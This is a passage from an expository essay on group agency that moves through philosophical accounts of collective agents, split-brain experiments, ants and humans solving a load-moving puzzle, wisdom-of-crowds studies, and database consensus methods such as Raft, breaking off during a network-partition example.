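The objection explains well why the group stays consistent, but it works less well for predicting its next decision. Someone who asked the three workers only whether they favoured the sacrifice would wrongly expect the company to refuse it. To predict the decision, they would also need to know what the group has already accepted and how it decides.

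Deflationary accounts try to do without group agents. The simplest treats a group's beliefs as a summary of its members' beliefs, and the workers are a counterexample to it. Kirk Ludwig's version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is harder to refute. When people say "we painted the house", he takes "we" to range over the individual painters, not to name a further thing that paints. The sentence is true if more than one person was an agent of a single event, the painting.

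"The workers gave up their pay rise" fits this analysis easily, since it describes one event with three agents. "The company believes the sacrifice is worthwhile" fits less well, because no worker believes it. A deflationist could say that each worker has agreed to treat the matter as settled when acting for the company. This translation seems to lose little except brevity, so the voting cases alone don't refute deflation. But they do show that a deflationist has to mention the members' rules and agreements as well as their opinions.

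### Two other criteria

Carol Rovane's criterion for an individual agent is a shared rational point of view. She holds that such an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to the standards of individual rationality, which include resolving contradictions, accepting what follows from one's beliefs, and ranking one's preferences coherently. A point of view consists of the thoughts that together form the proper basis for deliberation, and these thoughts can be spread over several people. They can also take up only part of one person's life, so one human being could contain more than one agent.

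Rovane therefore thinks members lose more through group agency than Pettit allows. On his view, each member remains intact as a person alongside the group, whereas she argues that unity in the group typically prevents its members from being fully unified over their whole lives. For example, an accountant might reason from her firm's point of view all day and from her own in the evening, and never weigh the two sets of reasons together.

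Jimmy Lewis-Martin objects that a commitment to rationality doesn't establish who belongs to the group. Someone who urges friends to vote for a party may care about its aims as much as its staff do, without being part of the party. He looks instead for processes that sustain one another and would each run down if the others stopped, like those in a plant's roots, stem and leaves. Such processes make something a distinct individual. To be an agent, it must also act on its surroundings in pursuit of goals or norms, though it needn't have a mind.

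He applies the test to John and Jane, who agree to paint their house together. If John is injured, Jane can carry on, so the pair is not a group agent. If they run a painting business in which he finds the customers and she does the painting, each job depends on the other, and the business may be a group agent. He also counts as a group agent a line of people who link up to get a lifebelt to a drowning swimmer, even though the line lasts only a few minutes. Philosophers who require a single system of beliefs and desires would not count it.

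This criterion allows a group to be one agent even if its beliefs are inconsistent. A university could contradict itself in public statements for years while its teaching, fees and administration sustained each other. Lewis-Martin would still count it as an agent, but anyone trying to hold it to its word might reasonably disagree.

### Integration as a test

A system can be tightly integrated without having any goals. Suppose a thousand weather stations feed one computer, which combines their readings and publishes a forecast. A change at any station can alter the forecast, so information from separate members governs what the whole does. But the network has no preference for rain or sunshine and does nothing to bring about either. By Pettit's standard, it has a picture of its surroundings but lacks the goals an agent needs. The example is consistent with the claim that a group must be integrated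 to be an agent, but it shows that integration is not enough.

Integration doesn't guarantee consistency either. The court that follows the majority on every question lets every judge's opinion count each time, and this produces the contradiction. List and Pettit describe a conflict between responsiveness to individuals and collective rationality. If the judges let one of them decide everything, the court becomes consistent by ignoring the other two. It is then doubtful whether the court is a group agent or just one judge.

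Groups whose members have little to do with each other are a harder test of the claim that integration is necessary. Suppose three trustees run a fund that repairs lighthouses. They live in different countries and meet for an hour a year to vote on whether each lighthouse is in danger, whether repairs would save it and whether the fund can afford them. The fund's rules determine everything else, and a clerk records the results and sends out the money. The trustees are weakly coupled and exchange very little information. Still, the fund has a goal, responds to evidence and keeps its commitments consistent, so it seems to meet Pettit's criterion better than many close-knit committees.

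The fund still counts as integrated under the definition used here, since the votes combine what the trustees know and the result governs what the clerk does. But this requires much less than constant contact or high bandwidth. The fund needs only enough communication to keep track of changes in the lighthouses and to pass its earlier decisions to whoever acts next. If the clerk's records were missing and nobody could remember the earlier votes, the trustees could contradict last year's decision even though none of them had changed their mind.

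## Patients whose brain hemispheres were disconnected

The lighthouse trustees can act as one agent although they hardly communicate. Some epilepsy patients are the reverse case, a single agent in which a surgeon has cut a major link. The *corpus callosum*, a band of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres, is the main connection between the two hemispheres of the human brain. In severe epilepsy, a seizure that starts in one hemisphere can spread to the other through the same fibres that carry information between them. If drugs don't help, a surgeon may cut the band, an operation called a *callosotomy*.

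The operation is now rare, and its effects are easy to miss. In *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* (2008), the philosopher Tim Bayne notes that people who have had it can drive, hold jobs and manage their daily routines. Early researchers were baffled that they couldn't find any impairment.

### Two answers from one person

In the 1960s, the neuroscientist Roger Sperry and his graduate student Michael Gazzaniga found a way to give each hemisphere different information. Each hemisphere mainly controls the hand on the opposite side of the body and receives touch from it. Each also receives visual information from the opposite half of the visual field, so the right hemisphere receives whatever is to the left of the point a person is looking at. In most people, only the left hemisphere controls speech. If a patient stares at a dot and a word flashes to the left of it too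 briefly for the patient to move their eyes, the word reaches only the right hemisphere.

Bayne describes showing a patient the word "key-ring" across the dot, with "key" on the left and "ring" on the right. The patient typically says they saw only "ring". But with the left hand, the same patient may pick out a picture of a key and ignore pictures of a ring and a key-ring. Both parts of the word have reached the patient's brain, but the patient does not combine them in speech or action.

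The same thing happens with touch. Fernandez (2025), in *New findings in split-brain science*, quotes the neuroscientist Michael Miller on patients who close their eyes and hold a comb. They can name the comb if it is in their right hand but not if it is in their left. If Miller asks them to use whatever is in their left hand, they run the comb through their hair.

The hands can even pursue different goals. In a passage reproduced in a University of Notre Dame handout, the philosopher Thomas Nagel described patients who saw "pencil" in one half of the visual field and "toothbrush" in the other, then felt behind a screen with both hands for the object. Each hand searched for its own object and discarded the other hand's. While this lasted, each hemisphere seemed to have its own goal and its own picture of the surroundings, which is what an agent needs.

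### Divided sight and shared responses

In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues reported on two patients who didn't fit this account, although surgeons had cut the whole callosum in both. The researchers showed them shapes and pictures in either half of the visual field and asked whether something had appeared, where it was and what it was. The patients answered in speech or with either hand. As in earlier studies, they couldn't compare a picture on the left with one on the right. But they could respond to pictures on either side in any of the three ways. On the classic account, they should have been able to respond to the left side only with the left hand.

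*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review Pinto later wrote with some of his critics, describes one of these results. A patient was better at matching pictures to each other when they appeared on the left, and much better at matching pictures to words when they appeared on the right. This was true whether the patient answered in speech, with the left hand or with the right hand. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the surgery had divided perception but not consciousness.

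The review also reports that every patient tested so far can say whether and where something has appeared, anywhere in the visual field. So when the earlier patients said they had seen nothing on the left, they may have meant that they couldn't identify or name what had appeared there.

Critics replied that the patients might have reached the same answers without a unified mind. Each hemisphere has some control over the arm on its own side, especially the upper arm. If a patient points with the right hand at something on the left, the right hemisphere may be moving that arm. De Haan and colleagues consider it unsettled whether this control is good enough to explain the results. The hemispheres might also have learned to signal to each other in the years since the operation. Even if neither explanation is right, two agents that coordinate their responses could look like one.

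*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) gives the critics more support, reporting no sign of unified responses in three newly tested people with complete cuts. Its visual test doesn't quite contradict Pinto's, because patients had to say how many fingers they saw, which is harder than saying where something appeared. The touch results are stronger evidence against a general claim of unity, since none of the three could reliably show on one hand where an experimenter had touched the other. De Haan reported unified localisation of touch in other split-brain patients in 2019, so patients may differ.

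### The ties that remain

A callosotomy leaves many connections intact below the cortex, the brain's outer layer. One structure there, the superior colliculus, combines visual information from both hemispheres and sends information back to both. Connections like these may explain some of what patients can still do. They can judge whether two tilted lines, one on each side of where they are looking, would meet if extended. If one dot flashes on the left and another soon afterwards on the right, they can see a single moving dot. Yet most of them can't say whether two shapes on opposite sides are the same.

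Moods also seem to pass between the hemispheres. In *Self-Consciousness and 'Split' Brains*, his review of a book on these patients, Godfrey-Smith writes that a distressing picture shown only to the right hemisphere seems to affect the mood of the left as well, though the left can't say what the picture was.

The hemispheres also share a body, and each can sense some of the movements the other causes. In *cross-cueing*, one hemisphere uses such a movement to find out what the other knows. A glance to the left can indicate where something appeared, and a slight tensing of the face may be enough even if an observer can't see it. Some patients, shown a picture on the left that they couldn't name, cued themselves more openly. They began writing with a finger of the left hand on the back of the right, which passed the information to the other hemisphere by touch, and an experimenter had to tell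 them not to.

De Haan and colleagues describe a more elaborate exchange with a patient known as Joe. The experimenters flashed a digit on the left, and Joe tried to guess it aloud. After each wrong guess, his left hand pointed up or down to show whether the next guess should be higher or lower. With only ten digits, four well-chosen guesses are always enough. The exchange looks like a conversation between two agents, but De Haan and colleagues point out that Joe may have known the digit all along and had trouble saying it.

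Cross-cueing is most useful when the possible answers are few and familiar. Three yes-or-no signals can distinguish eight objects if both hemispheres know which eight are possible, but they would convey very little about an unexpected photograph. Cross-cueing is therefore hard to rule out in an experiment that offers a patient a handful of familiar options.

Outside the laboratory, the hemispheres may not need to signal each other. People move their eyes, so both hemispheres soon see the same room, and both hear the same conversation. This shared input could explain much of the patients' ordinary behaviour. Bayne doubts that it explains everything, because the same information can lead to different actions if the hemispheres find different parts of it important, yet in daily life the patients rarely seem to be in conflict with themselves.

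### A centimetre of fibres

*Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (Santander, Bekir and colleagues, 2025) reports on patients who had all these ties, but some of them also had part of the callosum left. Of the six adults, four had complete cuts, one had about 62% of the callosum intact, and another, known as BT, had lost about 90% of it (Petrova, 2025, *A severed brain reveals an astonishing power to reroute communication*). BT's surgeon had meant to cut all of it but stopped when an artery became congested, leaving about a centimetre at the back, in a part called the *splenium*.

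According to the standard map of the callosum, fibres in different places carry different kinds of information, and the splenium carries mainly vision. Bekir and colleagues therefore expected BT to pass the visual tests and fail the others. They compared him with three patients with complete cuts, NR, TJ and LJ:

| Task | Must information cross? | BT | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count fingers seen on the right | no | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | – |
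| Count fingers seen on the left | yes | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Locate a touch, using the same hand | no | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Locate a touch, using the other hand | yes | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Name an object in the right hand | no | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Name an object in the left hand | yes | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |

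BT did about equally well whether or not information had to cross between the hemispheres. TJ insisted that she felt nothing in her left hand, so she tried to name an object held there only once. Yet she had made no mistakes in locating touches within either hand. When she used her right hand to copy patterns with coloured blocks, a task at which the right hemisphere is usually better, she couldn't even form a square. She said there was something wrong with her vision, and then copied most of the patterns easily with her left hand.

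Some of the differences are very small. The study counts NR, who named three of the five objects in his left hand, as failing to integrate, and BT, who named four, as integrated. The touch results are much clearer, especially TJ's 4 out of 30.

The brain scans support the same conclusion. Santander and colleagues measured how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together while the patients rested, and compared the results with scans of 100 healthy adults. After complete cuts, activity in the two hemispheres was largely unsynchronised. In both patients with partial cuts, it was about as synchronised as in the healthy adults.

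### How much of a link is enough

BT's case suggests that integration may not decline in proportion to the number of fibres lost. Bekir and colleagues propose that the remaining fibres can support the full exchange of information between the hemispheres unless their number falls below a threshold, when parts of the exchange fail. This could explain why an earlier patient, who may have had a smaller piece of the splenium left, could integrate some kinds of information but not others.

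Another possible explanation is that BT recovered over time. Researchers tested him about six years after his operation, and Miller says BT's scans showed signs of unusual routes from the front of the brain to the back. Other patients with only the splenium left had specific deficits when researchers tested them two to six months after surgery. Nobody tested BT that early, so he may have recovered gradually or never lost the ability.

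The remaining tenth of BT's callosum would also contain 20 to 25 million fibres if they were spread evenly, whereas the bedside tests required very little information to cross. A number from one to five is only about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3). Passing such a test shows that a message got through, but BT could pass even if his link were much slower or narrower than a complete callosum.

The scans cover far more of the brain, but hemispheres can also synchronize because they receive the same input. A Cognitive Neuroscience Society conference abstract describes a follow-up meant to find out how far a shared stimulus can make disconnected hemispheres look connected. Eight patients, six of them with complete cuts, watched a film in the scanner. Shared input is unlikely to explain BT's results, because the patients with complete cuts were in the same surroundings and had the same connections below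 the cortex, yet their hemispheres still fell out of sync.

BT also kept most of the benefit of the operation. His drop seizures, in which a person suddenly falls, became 98% less frequent. NR and TJ stopped having seizures, while LJ's drop seizures fell by only 20%. Results from so few patients can't establish how the size of a remnant affects seizures, but in BT a small part of the link preserved everything the tests measured, with little apparent loss of seizure control.

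### One agent, two, or no whole number

Whether these patients act as one is a separate question from whether they have one consciousness. Action is unified if what a person knows can guide everything they do, while consciousness is unified if all their experiences belong to a single point of view. Two people carrying a sofa can move almost as one body while having separate experiences. Conversely, Bayne describes three-year-olds who have sorted cards by colour and are then told to sort by animal. They can often state the new rule while still following the old one, but nobody concludes from this mismatch that each child has two minds.

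The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter argues in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* that each split-brain patient contains two minds and two intentional agents but is still one person. The hemisphere that speaks says "I" about anything either hemisphere has done. It may say "I didn't mean to do that" about something the left hand did, but never "she did it". In Schechter's view, neither agent can tell itself apart from the other, so each identifies with the whole patient, and this makes them one person.

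The writing on the back of the hand is some of her best evidence. To Godfrey-Smith it looks like an attempt to communicate, because the left hand writes where the other hemisphere can feel it rather than on the table. He also considers whether it might be a compulsion, as in patients with connected hemispheres whose hand moves against their will. He is convinced that there are probably two minds at least some of the time.

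Giulio Tononi reached a similar count with a different argument in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004). In his theory, a system is conscious if its parts integrate more information together than any larger system that contains them. When he removed the link between two halves of a simple model, one such system became two. The halves and a common source of input still formed a larger system, but it integrated very little information. If the theory is right, unity of consciousness depends on integration, and a patient with a complete cut should have two consciousnesses.

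Bayne argues that these patients have a single stream of consciousness. He notes that the surgery doesn't divide patients cleanly. One patient, N.G., couldn't match a pattern she felt with her right hand to one she saw on the left, but she could match a pattern she felt with her left hand to one she saw on the right. On Bayne's *switch model*, consciousness moves between the hemispheres and is unified at every moment. The model can explain the key-ring experiment if the patient is never conscious of "key" and "ring" at the same time. It less easily explains how two hands could search for different objects at the same time, unless consciousness switched rapidly between the hemispheres or one hand's search was unconscious.

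Nagel (1971), in *Brain bisection and the unity of consciousness*, suggested that there may be no whole number of minds in these patients. Michael Lockwood later made this more precise with the idea of *partial unity*. Suppose a patient feels anxious while one hemisphere sees "key" and the other sees "ring". The patient might experience the anxiety together with "key", and also together with "ring", without experiencing the two words together. The experiences would then neither divide cleanly between two minds nor all belong to one. Bayne finds it hard to conceive of such a mind, though he concedes that the raw data fit it better than they fit two separate streams of consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *Counting Subjects*, also defend the possibility that the number of conscious subjects is indeterminate.

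A variable number of agents is easier to accept than a variable number of consciousnesses. Many philosophers doubt that a patient could have one mind in daily life and two in the laboratory, because entering a laboratory doesn't change the connections in the brain. But the experiment does change what each hemisphere knows, and therefore what each is trying to do. The patient who searched for a pencil with one hand and a toothbrush with the other could reasonably count as two agents for those few minutes and as one agent while driving home.

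De Haan and colleagues agree that the evidence doesn't yet settle how many consciousnesses a patient has, and they suggest a test that requires no speech or movement. A patient would choose one of four options by imagining something, such as an activity, and a scanner would read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two independent choosers would agree about a quarter of the time, and ten times in a row less than once in a million attempts. If the choices were unrelated, it would be hard to maintain that one mind had made them. Agreement would be less informative, because two hemispheres that have spent their lives in the same body may well prefer the same things.

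## Ants and people moving the same load

The hemispheres of a split-brain patient can still signal to each other through the body they share. Longhorn crazy ants, which are about 2.5 mm long, are similarly linked when they carry a piece of food too heavy for one ant. Each ant grips the food with her jaws and can feel through it how the others are pulling.

Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues tested what this link can achieve by giving ants and people the same puzzle (*Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, 2025, first published online in December 2024). The movers have to get a T-shaped load through two narrow openings that join three chambers. The load fits through only if they turn it in a particular, roundabout sequence, and the most obvious first move, pushing the long end of the T into the first opening, is wrong.

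The researchers could build the maze at any size without changing its proportions. According to IFLScience's *Watch Ants Outsmart Humans in the Piano Movers Puzzle*, they tested single ants, groups of about 7 and about 80 ants, single people, and groups of 6 to 9 and of 26 people. The ants' load smelled of food, and their nest lay beyond the second opening. The people's load had wheels, and its handles measured how hard each person pulled.

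Some of the human groups could talk freely. Others wore masks and glasses and were not allowed to speak or gesture, so they could communicate only by pulling on the handles. This put them in much the same position as the ants, whose chemical signals were almost useless in the maze.

The blogger Marco Giancotti gives approximate success rates in his notes on the paper, *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People*:

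| Movers | Solved the maze | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| One ant | very rarely | none |
| About 7 ants | about half the time | none |
| About 80 ants | always | none |
| One person | about 60% | fewer than 13 attempts |
| Silent group of people | about 17% | fewer than 13 attempts |
| Talking group of people | about 75% | fewer than 13 attempts |

The ants had as many attempts as they needed, so their figures can't be compared directly with the people's. On average, people did better than ants, although the best ant groups beat the worst human ones. As the groups grew, ants improved greatly, people who could talk improved slightly, and people who couldn't talk got much worse.

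### How the load links the ants

An ant that has just taken hold of the load knows where the nest is and pulls towards it. After about ten seconds she loses her sense of direction and becomes a follower, pulling whichever way the load is moving where she holds it. New ants replace carriers that let go, so the group keeps receiving fresh information about the nest's direction.

The followers make the motion persist. Suppose seven ants pull in one direction with equal force, and one turns round and pulls the other way. The net pull falls from seven units to five, or by 29%. In a group of eighty it falls from 80 to 78, or by 2.5%, and the other ants hardly feel the difference. Followers in large groups also align more strongly with the motion. A large group that runs into a wall therefore tends to slide along it until it reaches an opening, while a small group wobbles and keeps returning to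 places it has already tried.

Dreyer and colleagues describe this persistence as a short-term memory. The followers feel which way the load is moving and keep it moving that way, so no ant has to remember its earlier direction. The memory lasts even after the ants that started the movement leave, because newcomers soon begin to follow it too. The effect resembles keeping one hand on the wall of a maze, except that the ants sometimes drift off the wall and hit it somewhere else, which keeps them from going in circles.

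The best evidence for this account is a computer simulation in which each ant pulls towards the nest for a while and then follows the load. None of the simulated ants has a map of the maze, yet their groups perform much like the real ones. The simulation can't rule out that real ants do something more complex, but it shows that these two behaviours are enough to produce similar performance.

When an obstacle blocks the direct route to the nest, the group begins to swing the load from side to side, which helps it find a way round. This swinging arises from the conflict between ants that pull towards the nest and ants that pull with the motion. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) reports that a model in which every ant knows the direction of the nest, and the load follows their average effort, can't explain the swinging.

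If the ants followed one another too much, the group couldn't respond to new information. Gelblum, Pinkoviezky and colleagues (2015), in *Ant groups optimally amplify the effect of transiently informed individuals*, found that the ants' rules keep the group near the boundary between wandering at random and moving in a straight line. There, the ants pull together well enough to move the load, but one newcomer who knows the way can still turn it. Group size also matters. National Geographic (2015) describes pairs of ants that get nowhere because each pulls her own way, and groups too large to steer round obstacles. The title of a later study, *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size*, also suggests that a leader has the most effect at an intermediate size.

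*Connecting cooperative transport by ants with the physics of self-propelled particles* (2023) calls the carrying group a "single effective agent", because the load moves much as one self-propelled particle would. That claim is about trajectories, which a particle can follow without goals or beliefs. Still, the group has something like a goal, since it keeps heading for the nest while its members come and go, and it responds to walls in a way that no single carrier does.

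### Why people gained so little

The silent human groups had a link much like the ants' and used it in a similar way. The first few pulls combined like a majority vote among the people who made them. Once the load began to move, everyone else quickly pulled the same way.

The problem was that the majority usually chose the obvious move. If 60% of people at some point in the maze favour a move that looks right but isn't, a majority of nine people deciding independently will choose it 73% of the time, and a majority of twenty-five will choose it 85% of the time. Pooling signals helped the agents listening for the tiger because each signal was more likely to be right than wrong. In this maze, pooling first impressions made the group more likely to make the common mistake.

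People may also have hidden their preferences. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that when people can't debate, they may support the option they expect others to choose. If everyone does this, the group can settle on a move that most members privately doubt. Some of the difficulty was physical, because a person at one end of a large load can't see everything happening at the other.

A pull also shows only which way someone wants the load to go now, not that they want to back it out, turn it and bring it in by the other end. This doesn't hinder ants, which have no such plans to convey. But people have different plans, and in Nautilus' *The Collective Power of Ants*, Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, gives these differences as a reason people find it hard to reach a consensus.

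So the silent groups were strongly coupled and, once moving, well coordinated, but poorly integrated. A member who had worked out the right sequence had almost no way to get the group to follow it.

Talking removed most of this disadvantage. Groups that could talk spent tens of seconds discussing a move before making it, which gave people time to argue for less obvious options but made these groups considerably slower than the others. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, the laboratory's own summary, they still performed about as well as their average member.

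The groups that could talk succeeded about 75% of the time, but they could have done much better if they had reliably followed whoever understood the maze. If 60% of people can solve it alone, a random group of six will include at least one person who can 99.6% of the time. The comparison is rough, because someone who can solve a small maze may struggle to direct five other people through a big one. But Dreyer and colleagues think the groups tended to adopt a leader informally and were not good at picking a competent one.

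### How much to credit to the coupling

Coupling through a shared object can give a group a useful ability that its members lack. The ants communicate only by pulling on the load, which transmits each pull to every carrier almost at once. But people linked in nearly the same way did worse in groups than alone, so coupling can't be the whole explanation. It worked for the ants because their rule for using it needs only the direction of motion, which a load can transmit.

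Comparing one ant with eighty also changes both the number of ants and the link between them. Having more ants could raise the chance of at least one success even without a link. If a lone ant solved the maze 3% of the time, for instance, eighty ants working separately on eighty small mazes would have a 91% chance of at least one success. But nearly all the other loads would be stuck, whereas eighty linked ants reliably deliver the one load they carry.

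The result also depends on the maze. Persistence helps when sliding along a wall eventually leads to an opening, but it can be a handicap elsewhere. Feinerman told CORDIS, in *Collective cognition in ants augmented by individual consciousness*, that collective motion helps ants get a load through a field of rocks but would leave them stuck in a dead end. Individual ants who know the way then have to free the group, so a colony benefits from having members who don't simply follow.

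The ants, being simpler, also had more to gain from working together. A lone ant almost always failed, so nearly any improvement in persistence would be a large gain, while a person working alone could already remember past attempts and plan ahead. In a statement quoted by SciTechDaily, the researchers point instead to the ants' common interests as sisters. That seems less relevant here, because everyone in a human group also wanted to get the load out. As Giancotti notes, the people had no pen and paper and no training in such puzzles, and with these they might have gained far more from working together.

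### When people see each other's guesses

Talking let people correct one another in the maze, but on other tasks a group does well because its members make different mistakes. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens to this advantage when people learn what others think. They divided 144 students in Zurich into twelve groups of twelve. The students sat in separate cubicles and answered six questions, such as how long the Swiss-Italian border is and how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006.

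Each student answered every question five times. On two of the questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's answers. Lorenz and colleagues paid the students only for accuracy, not for agreeing with each other.

The ordinary average was a poor guide to these quantities because a few people guessed far too high. The true number of murders was 198, but the first guesses averaged 838. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and so gives huge ones less weight. The geometric mean of the guesses about murders was 174.

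When the students saw other people's answers, their estimates moved much closer together and they became more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The true value was also closer to the edge of their range of estimates. To be sure of including it, an observer would have needed about one more estimate on each side of the middle than in groups that saw no one else's answers.

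An identity that Lorenz and colleagues cite helps to show what was lost. If errors are squared,

group's error = average individual error − diversity,

where diversity is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean. Suppose a jar holds 100 sweets and three people guess 70, 100 and 160. Their mean is 110, so the group's error is 10² = 100. The average individual error is 1,500 and the diversity is 1,400. If each person then moves halfway to the mean, the guesses become 90, 105 and 135. The mean is still 110 and the group's error is still 100, but the individual error has fallen to 450 and the diversity to 350.

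The individuals have therefore become much more accurate, even though the group hasn't. The same must have been true of the Zurich students on average, since their diversity fell while the group's error didn't rise. People who want to improve their own guesses therefore have good reason to look at other people's, but anyone who consults the group afterwards is worse off. If the three people moved four fifths of the way to the mean, they would say 102, 108 and 120, and anyone relying on them would conclude that the jar held more than 100 sweets.

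### Networks with and without a centre

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, challenged the idea that influence leaves a group no more accurate. They placed people recruited online in networks of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. Participants first answered alone, then saw the average answer of their neighbours in the network and could revise twice. In one kind of network, everyone had four neighbours. In the other, a star, one person was linked to all 39 others, who saw only that person's answer.

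Over thirteen trials, the average error in the equal networks fell from 0.70 to 0.62, measured in standard deviations of people's initial answers. The error fell in all but one trial. These groups also lost diversity, as the spread within each group shrank far more, from 0.96 to 0.55.

The gain depends on who changes their mind. If everyone in an equal network moves the same fraction of the way towards their neighbours, the group's average doesn't change. The average improves if the people furthest from the truth move most, as they tended to in the experiment. In the sweets example, if only the person who guessed 160 moves halfway to the mean, the group's average drops from 110 to about 102.

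A star network gives the central person much more weight. If everyone moves halfway towards what they see, the central person's first answer makes up half of the group's new average, compared with 2.5% for each person in an equal network. In his dissertation on the same research, Becker (2018) concludes that the accuracy of such a group depends only on the accuracy of its central members.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The groups in Zurich also had no dominant member, since everyone saw the same average or the same full set of answers. The shape of the network therefore can't explain why they failed to improve. But Lorenz and colleagues mention in a footnote that the groups' error did fall slightly. They attribute this to the average they showed the students, which was usually too high and so raised estimates that were mostly too low.

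*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) presents a model based on the Zurich data. In its simulations, whether influence helps or harms depends on how diverse and how accurate the group is at the start, which suggests that the question has no general answer. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect depends jointly on the network's centralisation and the distribution of first guesses.

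A dominant member can make a group's average more accurate even when that member is badly wrong. The border between Switzerland and Italy is 734 km long. The students' median first guess was 300 km, but a few enormous guesses raised their average to 1,959 km. If someone who guessed 300 km had been at the centre of a large star network, and everyone had moved halfway towards the guesses they saw, the average would have dropped to about 1,130 km, much closer to the true length.

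## Copies of a database that must answer as one

Companies keep several copies of their data so that it survives when a machine breaks and so that customers in distant places can reach it quickly. Two copies of a bank balance should never give different answers, whereas the Zurich students' guesses were most useful to an observer when they differed. Someone who pays in £100 and then checks the balance expects to see the £100, whichever copy answers. Engineers have an exact test for whether many copies behave as one, but researchers have no such test for ants or split-brain patients.

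### The test

Herlihy and Wing (1990), in *Linearizability*, call a system *linearizable* if its answers could all have come from a single copy handling requests one at a time. Requests take time and can overlap, but each must appear to take effect at one instant between when it is sent and when the reply arrives. If one request finishes before another begins, the imaginary single copy must handle them in that order.

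Suppose a railway company keeps several copies of a record of which platform the Edinburgh train leaves from. The requests below follow the pattern of one of Herlihy and Wing's examples:

| Seconds | Request | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Ana sets the platform to 4 | done |
| 2–9 | Ben sets the platform to 7 | done |
| 3–4 | Ana asks for the platform | 7 |
| 5–6 | Cara sets the platform to 4 | done |
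| 10–11 | Ben asks for the platform | 4 passes, 7 fails |

Ben waited seven seconds for confirmation, but Ana's reply shows that his change had taken effect by second 4. Cara's change began after that, so a single copy would have handled it after Ben's and would now hold a 4. If Ben gets a 7, no order of the five requests fits all the replies. If Ana hadn't asked, either reply to Ben would be consistent with a single copy, which could have handled his change and Cara's in either order because they overlapped.

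The test applies only to replies, so the copies may differ for a while as long as no reply reveals the difference. Herlihy and Wing also proved that a whole database passes if each record passes separately. But the test does not depend on what the records mean. If a clerk entered the three judges' contradictory majority verdicts, a linearizable database would return the same contradiction to everyone who asked.

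### Agreement by majority

The simplest way to pass the test is to keep one copy, but then one broken machine stops everything. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) describes a method called Raft that keeps working when some copies fail. One copy acts as leader. It receives every change, adds it to a numbered list and sends it to the others. Once a majority of the copies, including the leader, have stored the change, it is final. All the copies apply the same changes in the same order, so they end up with the same data.

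With five copies, a majority is three. Any two groups of three share at least one copy, because two separate groups would need six copies. A later decision therefore involves at least one copy that stored the earlier decision.

For example, suppose copies 1, 2 and 3 have stored a change when copy 1, the leader, breaks. A new leader needs three votes, and a copy never votes for a candidate whose list is less up to date than its own. Copies 4 and 5 missed the change, so copies 2 and 3 won't vote for them, and each can get at most two votes, its own and the other's. The new leader must therefore be copy 2 or copy 3, which both have the change.

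Copy 1 may come back and carry on as if it were still the leader. Raft deals with this by numbering each period of leadership and putting the number in every message. The other copies reject any message with an outdated number, and a leader that receives a higher number steps down. A leader that has lost contact with the others might not receive a higher number for some time, so to avoid giving outdated replies, it can check that a majority still follows it before it answers a question.

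### What agreement costs

The number of failures a group can tolerate grows slowly with its size:

| Copies | Majority | Failures tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |

A sixth copy would add nothing to five, because six copies need a majority of four and can still lose only two.

With *n* copies, each change takes 2(*n* − 1) messages, because the leader writes to all the others and each one replies. That is 8 messages for five copies and 12 for seven. With five copies, the leader has to wait only for the two fastest replies, so two slow copies don't delay it.

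The delay depends mostly on distance. Microsoft publishes median round-trip times for data sent between the sites of its Azure cloud service. In June 2025, the round trip from its East US site took 86 milliseconds to western Europe, 119 to Brazil, 165 to Japan and 201 to eastern Australia. If each of these five places had a copy and the leader were in the United States, the leader would wait 119 milliseconds for a majority to reply, or 201 for all the copies. If the European and Brazilian copies failed, the group could still make changes, but each would take 201 milliseconds.

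The two closest sites in Microsoft's data are 3 or 4 milliseconds apart, and copies in the same building are usually closer. If each change depends on the result of the one before, copies 4 milliseconds apart can make 250 changes a second, while the intercontinental group can make about 8. A customer in eastern Australia would wait about 320 milliseconds for each change, because the request also has to travel to the American leader and back.

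Copies at one site are fast, but they share risks. Five copies can keep working after losing any two machines, but a flood or power cut may stop all five at once. Correlated failures make extra copies less useful than their number suggests, just as correlated errors do for extra guesses of an ox's weight.

### When the network splits

Copies can form a majority only if enough of them can reach each other. In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer conjectured that no web service could guarantee consistency, availability and tolerance of a split network at once. Gilbert and Lynch (2002) proved this in *Brewer’s Conjecture and the Feasibility of Consistent, Available, Partition-Tolerant Web Services*. They define consistency as linearizability, and they call a service available if every working machine eventually answers every request it receives.

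Suppose the railway company has copies of its platform record in London and Leeds. Both copies hold the value 4 when a damaged cable stops all messages between the two cities.

1. Ana, in London, changes the platform to 7. No message from Leeds will arrive however long London waits, so an available service has to confirm her change without one.
2. Later Ben, in Leeds, asks for the platform, and an available service has to answer him too.
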